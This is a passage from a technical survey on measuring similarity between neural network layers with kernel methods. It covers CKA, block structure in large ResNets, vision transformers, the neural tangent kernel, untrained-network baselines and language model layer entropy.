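In the deepest network, which had 66 layers, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer to see whether these layers still improved the representation. Probe accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks but stopped rising less than halfway through the deepest one. The similarity results are consistent with the probe results here, but only the probe results show that the later layers were no better for the task.

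In maps comparing networks of different depths, each layer of the shallower network had a counterpart in the deeper one, and the deeper network's additional layers fell between these counterparts. The deeper network seemed to pass through the same representations in smaller steps.

Wider networks also produced more similar representations across training runs, with scores approaching 1, and the early layers reached this level at smaller widths than the later ones. Ordinary CKA's tendency to overrate the similarity of wide layers probably doesn't explain this result, because Kornblith and colleagues used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With that many inputs, two unrelated layers would each have to use about 500 directions to score even 0.05 by chance.

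They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 other classes. The two groups of networks had similar early layers on both sets of test images, but their later layers differed. This suggests that early layers compute features useful for many kinds of image, and that later layers specialize in the classes the network has to tell apart.

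Kornblith and colleagues tested whether two networks trained on the same classes have similar representations only because both separate those classes. They computed CKA for the images of one class at a time and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so the networks also agreed on how images differ within a class.

### Why residual networks produce a grid

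A residual network, or ResNet, consists of units with two paths. The branch passes the unit's input through a few layers, while the skip connection carries the input past them unchanged. The unit then adds the two results. In a 62-layer ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that the sums at the ends of the units resembled one another, while the activations inside the branches did not. This produced a regular grid in the plot of similarity between layers.

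A small calculation shows how addition creates this pattern. Let z₀ be the input to the first of two units, f₁ and f₂ the outputs of their branches, and z₁ = z₀ + f₁ and z₂ = z₁ + f₂ the sums. Suppose that each branch output is uncorrelated with everything before it, and that it uses neurons that were inactive until then. It also varies half as much as z₀, over the same number of directions. Linear CKA then gives these scores:

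| | z₀ | f₁ | z₁ | f₂ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₀ | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.94 |
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| z₁ | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| z₂ | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |

Cells that compare two sums are bright, while the rows and columns for the branches are dark. The sums score at least 0.94 with one another even though both branches added something entirely new. A high score between two sums in a residual network therefore doesn't mean that the units between them did little.

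When Kornblith and colleagues drew separate maps for the sums and the branches, the grid disappeared and a division into stages remained. A ResNet reduces the resolution of its internal image at a few points, and layers that work at the same resolution resembled each other more than layers at different resolutions did.

### Large blocks in oversized networks

Kornblith and colleagues had found no problem in their 62-layer ResNet, but larger ResNets look different. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width on CIFAR-10. The small networks showed the usual grid. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large block of similar layers appeared, mostly in the last two of the three stages. The block appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied. It also appeared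 in wide networks without skip connections, so those connections alone can't explain it.

Whether blocks appeared depended on the size of the network relative to the amount of training data. Narrower and shallower networks also developed blocks when trained on fewer images. Blocks also appeared at depths where adding layers barely improved accuracy. At the standard width, accuracy rose only from 94.2 percent with 56 layers to 94.4 percent with 164.

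Across training runs, layers outside the block resembled layers at the same relative depth in other networks, while layers inside it had very little in common with those of any other network, even one with the same design. Every run of a large network produced a block, but each block represented the images differently.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, by the same researchers, explains this. The layers in a block share one dominant component, which comes from a few images with very large activations (see the section on CKA). These images look alike, but the feature they share depends on the training run. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights.

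To test whether the background color was responsible, the researchers filled the whole image with the color of its top left pixel. In the first network, plain blue images produced larger activations than the photographs they came from, while plain white images produced much smaller ones. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In networks trained on scans of tissue samples, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

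The researchers then left the dominant images out of the comparison. Without the top 10 percent, the block disappeared in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1 percent was enough.

Very few images can produce this effect. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images have activations 30 times as large as the rest, all in one direction, and that the activations of the other 990 are spread over 100 directions. If two layers have only the large activations of those 10 images in common, their CKA is above 0.999. Without those images, it falls to the chance level.

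The researchers also compared the linear kernel with a Gaussian kernel and a cosine kernel, which uses only the angle between two activation vectors. The cosine kernel separates the images into two groups, the dominant ones and all the others. The Gaussian kernel treats each dominant image as unlike every other image, including the other dominant ones, because their vectors lie far apart even though they point in the same direction. The linear kernel gave the most pronounced blocks. The choice of kernel made little difference in small networks. It mattered much more in large ones, but that effect also disappeared when the researchers left out the dominant images.

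### Can a network do without the layers in a block?

If the layers in a block all represent the images in the same way, most of them might be unnecessary. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith tested this by deleting residual units one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but lowered it more in networks without one. Across training runs, how much accuracy fell seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was. Probe accuracy also rose very little inside a block. They suggested that a block could indicate redundant layers.

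The later finding about dominant images weakens the link between the block and redundancy. The high CKA scores came from these images, which are a small minority. On the other images the layers no longer formed a block, so the layers did change how the network represented them. Test accuracy is an average over all images, and the deletion test shows that it hardly depended on these changes. Researchers can use a CKA map to choose which layers to try deleting, but they have to delete the layers to find out whether the network needs them.

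A network can also learn without forming a block. In the 2022 work, the researchers penalized networks during training whenever the first component accounted for more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
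| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times the width | 80.3% | 81.4% |

The dominant component is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy. However, removing it may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers note that the penalty may affect training in other ways. Several ordinary training methods also weakened or removed the blocks, including randomly changing the colors of the training images and starting from a network trained on other data. The penalty and some of these methods also made separate training runs more alike.

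### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. Unlike small convolutional filters, its attention layers let each token use information from every other token, however far apart their patches are. An extra class token collects the information the network uses for its answer.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared four vision transformers with two ResNets. They trained most of the networks on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, and estimated CKA with the batch method from the previous section.

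The ResNets' maps showed distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The transformers' maps showed a nearly uniform grid, and even the lowest and highest layers were fairly similar.

Layer-by-layer comparisons of a ResNet and a transformer showed that their representations change at different rates. The lower half of the ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers, and the upper half matched about the next third. The transformer's highest layers had no close match in the ResNet, probably because those layers mostly update the class token.

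Raghu and colleagues traced part of the difference to attention. Each attention layer has several heads, which gather information separately. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. The researchers grouped the heads of the first unit by the average distance they covered and compared each group with the ResNet's early layers. Similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. Early access to the whole image therefore leads to features that a ResNet's early layers don't compute.

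Skip connections account for much of the uniformity. Raghu and colleagues divided the size of the activations that pass through a skip connection by the size of the branch's output. This ratio was much higher in the transformers than in the ResNet. In the calculation above, neighboring sums scored 0.97 with a ratio of 2, and they would score 0.998 with a ratio of 4.

They also trained transformers without skip connections in one unit. The layers before that unit then had very little similarity to the layers after it. When the unit was in the middle of the network, performance dropped by 4 percent. This is stronger evidence than the ratios because it shows how the similarity map changes without the connections. It also shows that a transformer can keep most of its performance without a uniform map.

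*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) similarly warns that high similarity between a vision transformer's layers may partly reflect its residual pathways. The uniform grid shows that early information remains in later layers, but not how much each layer contributes.

Some of the information that remains is about position. Raghu and colleagues compared single tokens from the last unit with each patch of the original image. A transformer token was most similar to the patch at its own location, whereas the ResNet's activations at one location were about equally similar to patches across a large part of the image.

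### How maps change during training

Blocks form very early in training. In the 2022 work on block structure, the first component of a 110-layer ResNet began to account for most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Some structure was visible in the map by the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training images), and the map hardly changed after the twentieth. But the dominant images kept changing until much later, so similar-looking maps reflected different groups of images at different times. A stable map therefore doesn't mean that the representations have stopped changing.

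Comparing a layer with itself at different points in training shows this more directly. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, drew one map per layer, with training epochs instead of layers on both axes. A block marks a period in which the layer changed little. They trained most of their networks for 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks had learned to label every training image correctly.

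Layer-by-layer comparisons divide training into three phases. The network first learns general features, then memorizes unusual or mislabeled images until it fits the training data perfectly. After that, its representations keep changing while the fit stays perfect. In a vision transformer, most layers had clear blocks that matched these phases, and the layers changed at the same time. In an 18-layer ResNet, the layers changed at different times, and only some had blocks that matched the phases. Sharon and Dar attribute the transformer's synchronized changes to its skip connections.

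The blocks were also clearer in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent than in those trained with Adam, a popular variant that rescales the step for each weight.

The match between blocks and phases is partly a result of the method, because Sharon and Dar used the CKA maps to place the boundary between the first two phases by hand. The match at the boundary between the second and third phases is better evidence, because they set that boundary where the training error fell below 0.001. The synchronized changes in the transformer don't depend on either boundary.

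Even in a detailed map, each CKA score averages over everything a layer represents. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* compares layer 8 of a vision transformer after one epoch with all 12 layers over 120 epochs. The scores captured the general trend but not the variety of ways in which individual features of that layer developed.

### Do networks with similar layers take the same steps?

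Two networks can have the same representation in their last layer but different ones in the layers before it. For instance, one could sort images by shape and then by color, while the other did the reverse. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, looked for such differences in four large networks.

| Network | Design | Training task |
|---|---|---|
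| ViT | Transformer | Classify labeled images |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Classify labeled images |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Learn from images without labels |
| iGPT | Transformer | Predict the next pixel |

Instead of CKA, they used information imbalance, which depends only on which images are close to each other. For each of N images, it finds the nearest neighbor in layer A and looks up that neighbor's rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest image. Then

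Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank

Δ is close to 0 if the two layers agree on every nearest neighbor and about 1 if the layers are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. Mahaut and Baroni used 10,000 images, so a value of 0.2 means that an image's nearest neighbor in A ranks about 1,000th in B on average. Unlike CKA, Δ can change when the layers are swapped. Layer A may predict the neighbors in B well even though B predicts those in A poorly, which suggests that A contains information that B lacks.

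Within each network, layers that were farther apart were generally less alike, as in the earlier CKA maps. The change was smooth in the transformers but irregular in ConvNeXt. Measured from its middle layer, the imbalance was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. Mahaut and Baroni confirmed that the number of images didn't cause these jumps. ConvNeXt was the only convolutional network in the main comparison, so the jumps could be specific to its design.

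Between networks, early layers generally matched other early layers best, and the same was true of middle and late layers. This agrees with the earlier comparisons of ResNets without blocks, and it holds for networks trained on different tasks. The main exception was iGPT, whose layers were all very similar to one another, with an imbalance of at most 0.15, and were closest to the early layers of the other networks.

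DINOv2's late layers predicted the neighbors in iGPT's layers with an imbalance of 0.6 or less, but the imbalance reached 0.92 when iGPT's layers were used to predict the neighbors in DINOv2's late layers. The other networks' layers seem to lack some of the information that DINOv2 retains until the end.

To find out what this information might be, Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, color warmth and texture. They then measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbors belonged to one of its groups. The share expected by chance is about 15 percent. In the early layers of all four networks, the share was more than 48 percent. In the late layers, it fell considerably for ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high for DINOv2 and iGPT.

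The networks therefore go through the early steps in the same order, from colors and textures toward the content of the image, but they treat the simple features differently afterward. The two classifiers discard much of the information about these features, because they can name an object without it. DINOv2 keeps it and still groups images by content in its late layers. iGPT groups images by content in its middle layers, but this grouping breaks down toward the end, where the network has to predict individual pixels.

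## How much of the change with depth comes from training?

Even before training, each layer of a network has a different kernel from the one before it, because random weights and a nonlinear function are enough to change the similarities between inputs. A trend across the layers of a trained network may therefore have existed before training, and researchers can check this by comparing the network with an untrained one. For very wide layers, researchers can calculate the untrained kernels exactly from theory.

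### What random layers do to similarities

Suppose a layer consists of rectifying neurons (ReLUs), which output zero for negative values, and their weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. If the layer is very wide, so many neurons contribute to the inner product of two inputs' activations that chance barely affects it. The inner product then depends only on the lengths of the two incoming vectors and the angle between them, so each layer's kernel is a fixed function of the previous layer's kernel.

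Cho and Saul (2009) derived this function in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. If the weights have the right scale, the lengths stay the same and the cosine ρ between two inputs becomes

ρ′ = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π

Two perpendicular inputs start with a cosine of ρ = 0, which rises to 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two, 0.605 after three and about 0.87 after ten. The cosine rises regardless of the labels, because a ReLU can't output a negative number. For perpendicular inputs, about a quarter of the neurons are active on both, and each of these adds a positive term to the inner product, while the rest add zero.

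In the four-input example, two inputs with the same label start at opposite corners of the square, with a cosine of −1, and two inputs with different labels start perpendicular. The table shows the effect of three wide random layers. The last two columns give linear CKA with the original labels, which are plus when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and with simpler labels given by the sign of x₁ alone.

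| Layer | Cosine, same label | Cosine, different label | CKA with original label | CKA with sign of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Random layer 1 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Random layer 2 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Random layer 3 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Alignment with the original label rises at every layer, although the network was never trained on labels. A linear model can't predict this label from the raw coordinates, but it can from the output of any random layer. Alignment with the sign of x₁, which the raw coordinates already contain, falls slightly, so whether random layers help depends on the task. With many more layers, both scores would approach 0.58, because the inputs become equally dissimilar, which favors neither set of labels.

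The same layers' CKA with the raw input also falls gradually, from 0.97 to 0.95 to 0.93. Similarity maps of trained networks show a similar decline as layers get farther apart.

Cho and Saul tested whether random depth helps on real tasks. They put their kernels into support vector machines, classifiers that use only the kernel values, and applied them to two sets of small images designed to favor deep networks. In one set, the task was to decide whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall. Their best kernel had an error of 22.4 percent, compared with 24.0 for a Gaussian kernel and 22.5 for a trained deep network. Kernels that imitated several layers often did better than those that imitated one. The 22.4 percent is the lowest error among many variants, so it probably slightly overstates the method's accuracy, but it shows that untrained depth can make a task easier.

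### Predicting with an untrained network

If a very wide network has random weights, its outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, and the last kernel gives their covariances. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) derived the kernels for deep networks with any activation function. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) showed that, under broad conditions, random networks approach a Gaussian process as their layers widen.

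Lee and colleagues used the untrained kernels to classify images. They used the labels only in a regression on the final kernel. The table compares the test accuracy of the best kernel with that of the best trained network, both with ReLU and fully connected layers.

| Data set | Training images | Trained network | Untrained kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
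| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The trained networks could adapt their layers to the task but gained no clear advantage from doing so. This result doesn't extend to networks designed for images, since the 10-layer convolutional network in the previous section reached 93.9 percent on CIFAR-10.

Random layers can also move inputs apart. With the tanh function, the outcome depends on the scale of the random weights and of the constants added to each neuron. If the constants dominate, all inputs become alike, as they do with ReLU, but if the weights dominate, similar inputs move apart. Lee and colleagues found that the kernels predicted best near the boundary between these two cases, where differences between inputs persist through the most layers. An untrained baseline therefore has to match the trained network's activation function and starting weights.

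### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at the two inputs.

A layer kernel compares the activations of one layer, while the NTK involves every weight in the network. They are related because the output's sensitivity to a last-layer weight is the activation that weight multiplies. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) express the NTK as the kernel of the last hidden layer plus a term that comes from the earlier weights.

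The NTK, K, determines how training changes the output f. With squared error and very small training steps,

df(x)/dt = η·Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Each training error changes the output for x in proportion to the similarity between x and that training input.

Arthur Jacot and coworkers showed in 2018 that K stays constant throughout training in one version of the infinite-width limit. The network has so many weights that each barely changes, and the activations in the hidden layers stay at their untrained values. The trained network then makes the same predictions as a regression with its starting kernel. It has learned how to combine similarities that its random weights already provided, but those similarities don't depend on the training data. In this sense, a network with a frozen kernel learns no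 features. Researchers call this the lazy regime, as opposed to the rich regime, in which the kernels change substantially.

Whether a very wide network is lazy also depends on the scale of its output at the start of training, and other versions of the infinite-width limit let the features change. *Dynamical Mean Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations for one such limit. The equations track two kernels at every layer during training, one for the activations and one for the gradients.

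### How kernels align with the task during training

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function shows how training changes both kinds of kernel. Its output is f(x) = aᵀWx, where W holds the hidden layer's weights and a holds the output weights. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, give its NTK as

K(x, x′) = (Wx)ᵀ(Wx′) + ‖a‖²·xᵀx′

The first term is the hidden layer's kernel. The second is the kernel of the raw inputs, multiplied by a constant.

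Suppose the network learns the sign of x₁ in the four-input example. A wide hidden layer with small random weights initially treats x₁ and x₂ alike, so the hidden layer's kernel and the NTK both have an alignment of 0.71 with the label. Training makes every hidden neuron respond almost only to x₁, which raises the hidden layer's alignment to 1. The NTK's alignment reaches only 0.89, because its second term still gives x₂ as much weight as x₁. Measurements of the NTK during training therefore can't replace measurements of the layers.

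Atanasov and colleagues also found that this change can happen before the network's performance improves. When the weights are near zero, small changes to them barely affect the error, so it stays high while the kernel aligns with the task. The error falls only later, when the kernel grows in scale without changing direction. They call this silent alignment. In a small ReLU network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the NTK aligned with the labels in about a sixth of the time it took the error to start falling. The network's final predictions closely matched a regression with the final NTK, but not one with the initial NTK.

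Silent alignment requires small starting weights and inputs that vary equally in every direction. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as most real data do, the kernel keeps changing while the error falls. Researchers can't always tell from a plot of error over time when the features changed.

*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) measured the change in larger networks. They computed the NTK of a 19-layer convolutional network at many points during training on CIFAR-10. Its CKA with the labels rose on both training and test images, and its variation became concentrated in fewer directions. The effective rank, a measure of the number of directions similar to the participation ratio, fell to less than 10 percent of its starting value early in training. The share of the largest 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues grew to more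 than 70 percent of the total.

These measurements follow one network from its random starting weights, which serve as the baseline. The small batches Baratin and colleagues used (100 images) probably don't explain the rise in CKA, because chance scores are lower for a kernel that uses fewer directions.

They then replaced many of the training labels with random ones. While the network was still improving on test images, its NTK aligned much better with the true labels of the test images than with the partly random training labels. The network was therefore learning real class structure as well as memorizing. In another experiment, they added 1,000 digits with random labels to 10,000 ordinary ones, and alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits.

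Baratin and colleagues also split the NTK into one part for each layer's weights. The parts for several middle layers reached a CKA above 0.5 with the labels, but those for the last layers scored lower. They had expected a steady rise with depth and could not explain the drop. Each part measures how the output responds to changes in that layer's weights, so the drop doesn't mean that the activations in the last layers fit the task less well.

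### What a layer's spectrum predicts

Canatar and Pehlevan considered a linear model trained on one layer's activations and asked how the layer's eigenvalues and eigenvectors determine the model's error on new inputs.

They define the cumulative power, C(d), as the share of the target that lies in the first d components. With squared error and the same kernel, C(d) equals 1 minus the error curve e(d), where e(d) is scaled to start at 1.

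The eigenvalues determine how much data regression needs to learn each component. On a suitable scale, a component with eigenvalue λ takes about 1/λ examples, so regression learns the strongest components first. Suppose 80 percent of the target lies along a component with eigenvalue 0.1, and 20 percent along one with eigenvalue 0.001. About 10 examples would reduce the error to 0.2, and removing the rest would take about 1,000. More generally, if the gaps between eigenvalues are large and n examples are just enough to learn the first d components, the error is about 1 − C(d). Regression cannot learn a component with an eigenvalue of zero from that layer, however many examples it has.

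Two layers can have the same error curve and still need very different amounts of training data. Interpreting the number of components as the amount of training data, as Montavon and Müller suggest, therefore also requires the eigenvalues.

Canatar and Pehlevan then trained 48 versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different training settings and kept the 36 that reached 95 percent accuracy on the training images. Their test accuracy ranged from 58.2 to 94.7 percent. CKA with the labels rose from layer to layer on both training and test images, while CKA with the raw images fell. The table shows how strongly alignment correlated with test accuracy across the 36 networks.

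| Alignment with the labels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Average over layers | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Alignment averaged over layers predicted accuracy better than the last layer's alignment did, but Canatar and Pehlevan thought of averaging after examining three of the same networks, so it needs testing on others. Training settings also affected both alignment and accuracy. Momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, correlated at 0.82 with the last layer's alignment on test images but only at 0.45 with test accuracy.

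Those curves come from the end of training, so they don't show how much of the rise with depth existed at the start. Canatar and Pehlevan provide an untrained baseline for the last two hidden layers of the three networks they examined. Before training, the target was spread over hundreds of components in both layers. In the most accurate network, training concentrated it into about ten strong components in each layer, which matches the number of classes. The least accurate network also fitted the training images, but training concentrated the target in the leading components of its last hidden layer and hardly at all in the layer before.

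The third network had an alignment of nearly 1 in both layers on the training images but a test accuracy of only 75.2 percent. The second-to-last layer still had many weak components. These barely affect CKA, but regression can use them to fit noise. Canatar and Pehlevan therefore argue that no single alignment score can determine a regression's error.

### Theories of how layer kernels change

One way to explain these changes is to start with the infinitely wide untrained network and calculate corrections for finite width. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) does this for a task with the same kind of label as the four-input example. The corrected output kernel has a higher CKA with the labels than the untrained kernel, and simulated networks show the same increase. The correction shrinks toward zero as the number of neurons becomes much larger than the number of training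 inputs.

Such corrections predict the right direction of change but may underestimate its size. Canatar and Pehlevan point out that these theories treat the change in each kernel as small, whereas the last layers of their best network came close to the ideal kernel for the task.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) studies larger changes in infinitely wide networks in the rich regime. If training includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, the final network predicts like kernel regression with a kernel that has adapted to the data. Without weight decay, the final network generally doesn't have this form. Training with added random noise also produces a kernel predictor, but its adapted kernel is different. A trained network can be equivalent to a kernel method and still have learned features, because its kernel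 depends on the data.

### Removing similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks may have similar layers simply because they received the same images. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, the first layers of almost any network will represent them similarly. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing this shared part before comparing the layers:

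1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs and the Gram matrix K of the layer.
2. Find the number α that makes αK₀ as close as possible to K.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues and rescale, so that the result is a valid Gram matrix again.
5. Do the same for the other layer, and compute CKA between the two results.

One demonstration used two random networks, made by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained ResNet and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 scored 0.95. After the adjustment, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as one would expect, at 0.72 compared with 0.43. With so few images, sampling bias could account for part of the remaining similarity.

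Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test on 50 pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other CIFAR-10 photographs. A pair passed if its similarity was significantly higher than that of random networks, which they made by either adding noise to trained weights or shuffling the weights within each layer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed.

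| Block of layers | CKA: noise | CKA: shuffled | Adjusted CKA: noise | Adjusted CKA: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment helped in the third and fourth blocks but hardly at all after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers of these networks may really differ, because the two sets of photographs contain different classes. But they acknowledge that subtracting a multiple of K₀ may not remove everything a deep layer inherits from the inputs.

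The four-input example shows how much this subtraction can miss. Each random layer's centered kernel is a multiple of the raw kernel plus the label pattern. Subtracting the raw part leaves only the label pattern, so the adjusted CKA is 1 between any two random layers and between each random layer and the labels. A researcher who relied on the adjustment would conclude that the untrained layers had learned the task perfectly.

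The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Two very wide untrained networks with the same design have identical kernels at every layer, so their CKA is 1 even after input similarity is removed. This adjustment therefore doesn't replace a comparison with untrained networks.

### Which patterns need an untrained baseline?

Several patterns from earlier sections can arise without training. The table lists what random layers can already produce.

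| Pattern in trained networks | What can produce it without training |
|---|---|
| Similarity between layers falls with distance | Each random layer changes the kernel a little |
| A residual network's map shows a grid | Skip connections carry activations past the branches |
| The early layers of different networks match | Both networks inherit similarities from the inputs |
| All inputs become more alike with depth | ReLU layers pull inputs together |
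| A task becomes easier from layer to layer | Random nonlinear layers can expose a label |

To test any of these, a researcher can repeat the analysis with the same inputs and architecture but new random starting weights, preferably for several draws. Adding noise to trained weights, as Cui and colleagues did, is a weaker control because it changes the scale of the weights. That scale can determine whether inputs move together or apart, as it does in the tanh networks.

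A separate baseline matters less when the experiment varies training while holding the architecture fixed. For example, Baratin and colleagues' curves start from random weights, and the large blocks in oversized ResNets appear only after training begins. Differences between networks with the same architecture but different training data also can't come from the architecture alone.

Training can reverse what random layers do, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't give the share of a change that comes from training. If random layers pull two classes together and training pushes them apart, the trained network may show almost no change with depth even though it has learned a lot.

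## What do kernel methods show about the layers of language models?

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one activation vector for every token. To build a Gram matrix with one row per text, researchers need a single vector for each text, so they have to pick one token's vector or combine several. The choice matters because most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a token's activations can't reflect anything that comes later in the text. The last token's activations can reflect the whole text, but the model uses them mainly to predict what comes next.

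### Which activations should stand for a text?

Wang and colleagues compared several choices with corrected CKA. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and let it write 128 tokens. They compared the resulting activations with those of the image network DINOv2 on the captioned images. The table gives scores for the language model's last layer and the share of ten nearest neighbors that the two models have in common.

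| Vector for each caption | Corrected CKA | Shared neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Average over generated tokens | 0.41 | 15% |
| Largest value of each neuron over generated tokens | 0.35 | 12% |
| Attention-weighted average over generated tokens | 0.29 | 10% |
| Best single generated token | 0.29 | 9% |
| Average over prompt tokens | 0.18 | not given |

The plain average over the response did better than any single token, even though Wang and colleagues picked the best token by its score. This suggests that different parts of the response contain different information about the scene. Averaging over the prompt worked only about as well as using the vectors near its end. Early prompt tokens lack the context that follows them, so including them can dilute the average.

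The text that the model reads also affects the score. When Qwen3-14B processed responses written by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, the score rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. In one response, OLMo3 placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. Wang and colleagues suspect that such errors conflict with what Qwen3 has learned. When they made Qwen3 begin its response with the generic phrase "Let me recall what I know", the score jumped before the response contained any details of the scene.

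Two studies of the same layer can report very different similarities because they used different tokens or prompts. A comparison between layers or models is meaningful only if these choices stay fixed.

### Matrix-based entropy

Many studies of language models examine one layer at a time and ask how many directions its activations use. They often measure this with matrix-based entropy. If λ₁, …, λᵣ are the nonzero eigenvalues of a Gram matrix, dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The entropy is

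S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 if the activations use only one direction and log r if they use r directions equally. Its exponential, exp(S), can be read as an effective number of directions. The table applies this to the four-input example and repeats the linear CKA with the labels.

| Layer | Shares | Entropy | Effective directions | CKA with labels |
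|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0.96 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.94 |

Entropy rises when layer 1 adds a weak third direction and falls when that direction becomes dominant in layer 2. The label is most prominent in layer 2, although layer 1 has the highest entropy. Entropy doesn't depend on labels, so it can't show on its own that a layer suits a particular task.

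Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a more general formula with a parameter α:

S_α = log(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the entropy above. With α = 2, it is the logarithm of the participation ratio, which earlier sections used to estimate chance levels for CKA.

Skean and colleagues apply the measure to two Gram matrices. For prompt entropy, each row is a token from a single text, so the entropy measures how much the tokens of that text differ. For dataset entropy, each row is the average vector of a whole text, so the entropy measures how much the texts differ. Both use a linear kernel without centering, so a large component shared by all the rows lowers the entropy even if the rows differ in other ways.

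### Middle layers often work better than the last layer

People who need one vector per text to search or sort documents, for example, have usually taken it from the last layer. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for these vectors, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. They tested autoregressive transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), Mamba (which also reads text in order but uses recurrence instead of attention) and BERT (which can use the words on both sides of each token).

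In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already reported a gain of at least 2 percent in three architectures. Picking the best of many layers by their test scores will produce some gain by chance, so the smallest improvements may not be real. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest improvements or why the best layers cluster near the middle.

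The finding applies to text given to the model. Wang and colleagues also found that intermediate layers matched the image network best for prompt tokens, but later layers matched it best for generated tokens. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that late layers mainly represent the next token, which carries little information about a caption the model has just read but a lot about a scene it is describing.

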